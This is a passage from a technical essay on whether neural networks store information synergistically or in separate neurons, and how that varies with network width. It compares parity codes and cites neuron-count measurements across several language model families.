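Proca and colleagues conjecture that a small network may use synergy because it needs a more efficient code. Having few neurons does limit duplication. If ten binary neurons have to store ten independent bits, they can't store any bit twice. But there are still two equally compact ways to store them.

Consider two codes that each store ten bits in ten neurons. The first gives each bit its own neuron. In the second, neuron 1 carries bit 1, and each later neuron carries whether its bit differs from the one before. Bit 10 can be read from a single neuron in the first code, but in the second it is the parity of all ten. A shortage of neurons does not by itself favor the second code, which uses just as many and is far more fragile.

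MMI could hide this distinction. If the next layer preserves all ten activations, MMI assigns both codes the same average pairwise synergy, which is higher than for ten copies of one bit. An experiment that used MMI and made neurons scarcer could therefore appear to show a shift from redundancy to synergy even if every neuron held a separate fact.

A shortage of neurons can also lead a network to store less detail. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each. The narrow autoencoder layers that Gutknecht and colleagues trained also had less spare capacity. Neither study shows that a shortage of neurons favours storing information in combinations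 of neurons over storing it in separate ones.

Whether synergy should shrink or grow with network width therefore depends on its cause. If scarce capacity causes synergy, adding neurons while the tasks stay the same should reduce it. If synergy comes from the need to combine inputs, width should matter less than the tasks. If it comes from the number of groups that neurons can form, it should grow with width. The generative networks of Tax and colleagues give some support for growth, since the synergistic share for larger groups of neurons peaked in larger networks. The wider logic-gate networks of Proca and colleagues cannot test the scarcity explanation, because ten neurons can already easily store the one or two bits needed, as can twenty.

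According to Riedl and Rosas, greater width lowers synergy. This fits the scarcity explanation but complicates their claim about capable systems, since developers often make models more capable by making them wider. The finding and the claim are compatible if larger models also have more to store. Language models usually predict text better as they grow, which suggests that smaller ones lacked room for something useful. Relative to what it could learn, a large model could be as short of neurons as a small one.

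### From ten neurons to billions of parameters

The best evidence on size comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues. In 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, the researchers measured how many of the most active neurons a model has to keep on each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, but the number needed rose.

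| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. A larger model therefore looks sparser by the share of neurons it needs but more distributed by their number, much as normalised synergy and synergy in bits can move in opposite directions. A prediction can need more neurons without needing them jointly, because each could add its own evidence. But the figures do rule out the idea that a large model makes each prediction with a handful of neurons.

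The reply also qualifies the result from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. Counting it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8 to about 18 per cent, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together.

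These results don't measure synergy, and the original method is hard to apply to a large model. A layer of ten neurons has 45 pairs, and most of them could plausibly matter in a network trained on one or two tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement form 19,900 of those pairs, or about two in ten million. Even if all of them were entirely synergistic, the average over the whole model would barely change.

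Riedl and Rosas suggest getting around the problem for attention heads by grouping them into a few functional modules and decomposing the information those modules carry. The same approach could work for the neurons behind a known skill, but it would measure synergy between modules and miss any synergy within them.

The small networks also differ from language models in more than width. Proca and colleagues trained theirs on one or two tasks with a few input dimensions, and most had only one or two hidden layers. A language model learns a vast number of overlapping tasks from text, and its attention heads can combine distant pieces of information before they reach any MLP neuron. More tasks could lead neurons to serve several purposes in combination, while more layers give the model more chances to compute a result and store it in a readable form. The small-network experiments did not vary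 the number of tasks or layers enough to show which effect is stronger, so we cannot predict from them whether a model with billions of parameters will be more or less synergistic than a network of ten neurons.
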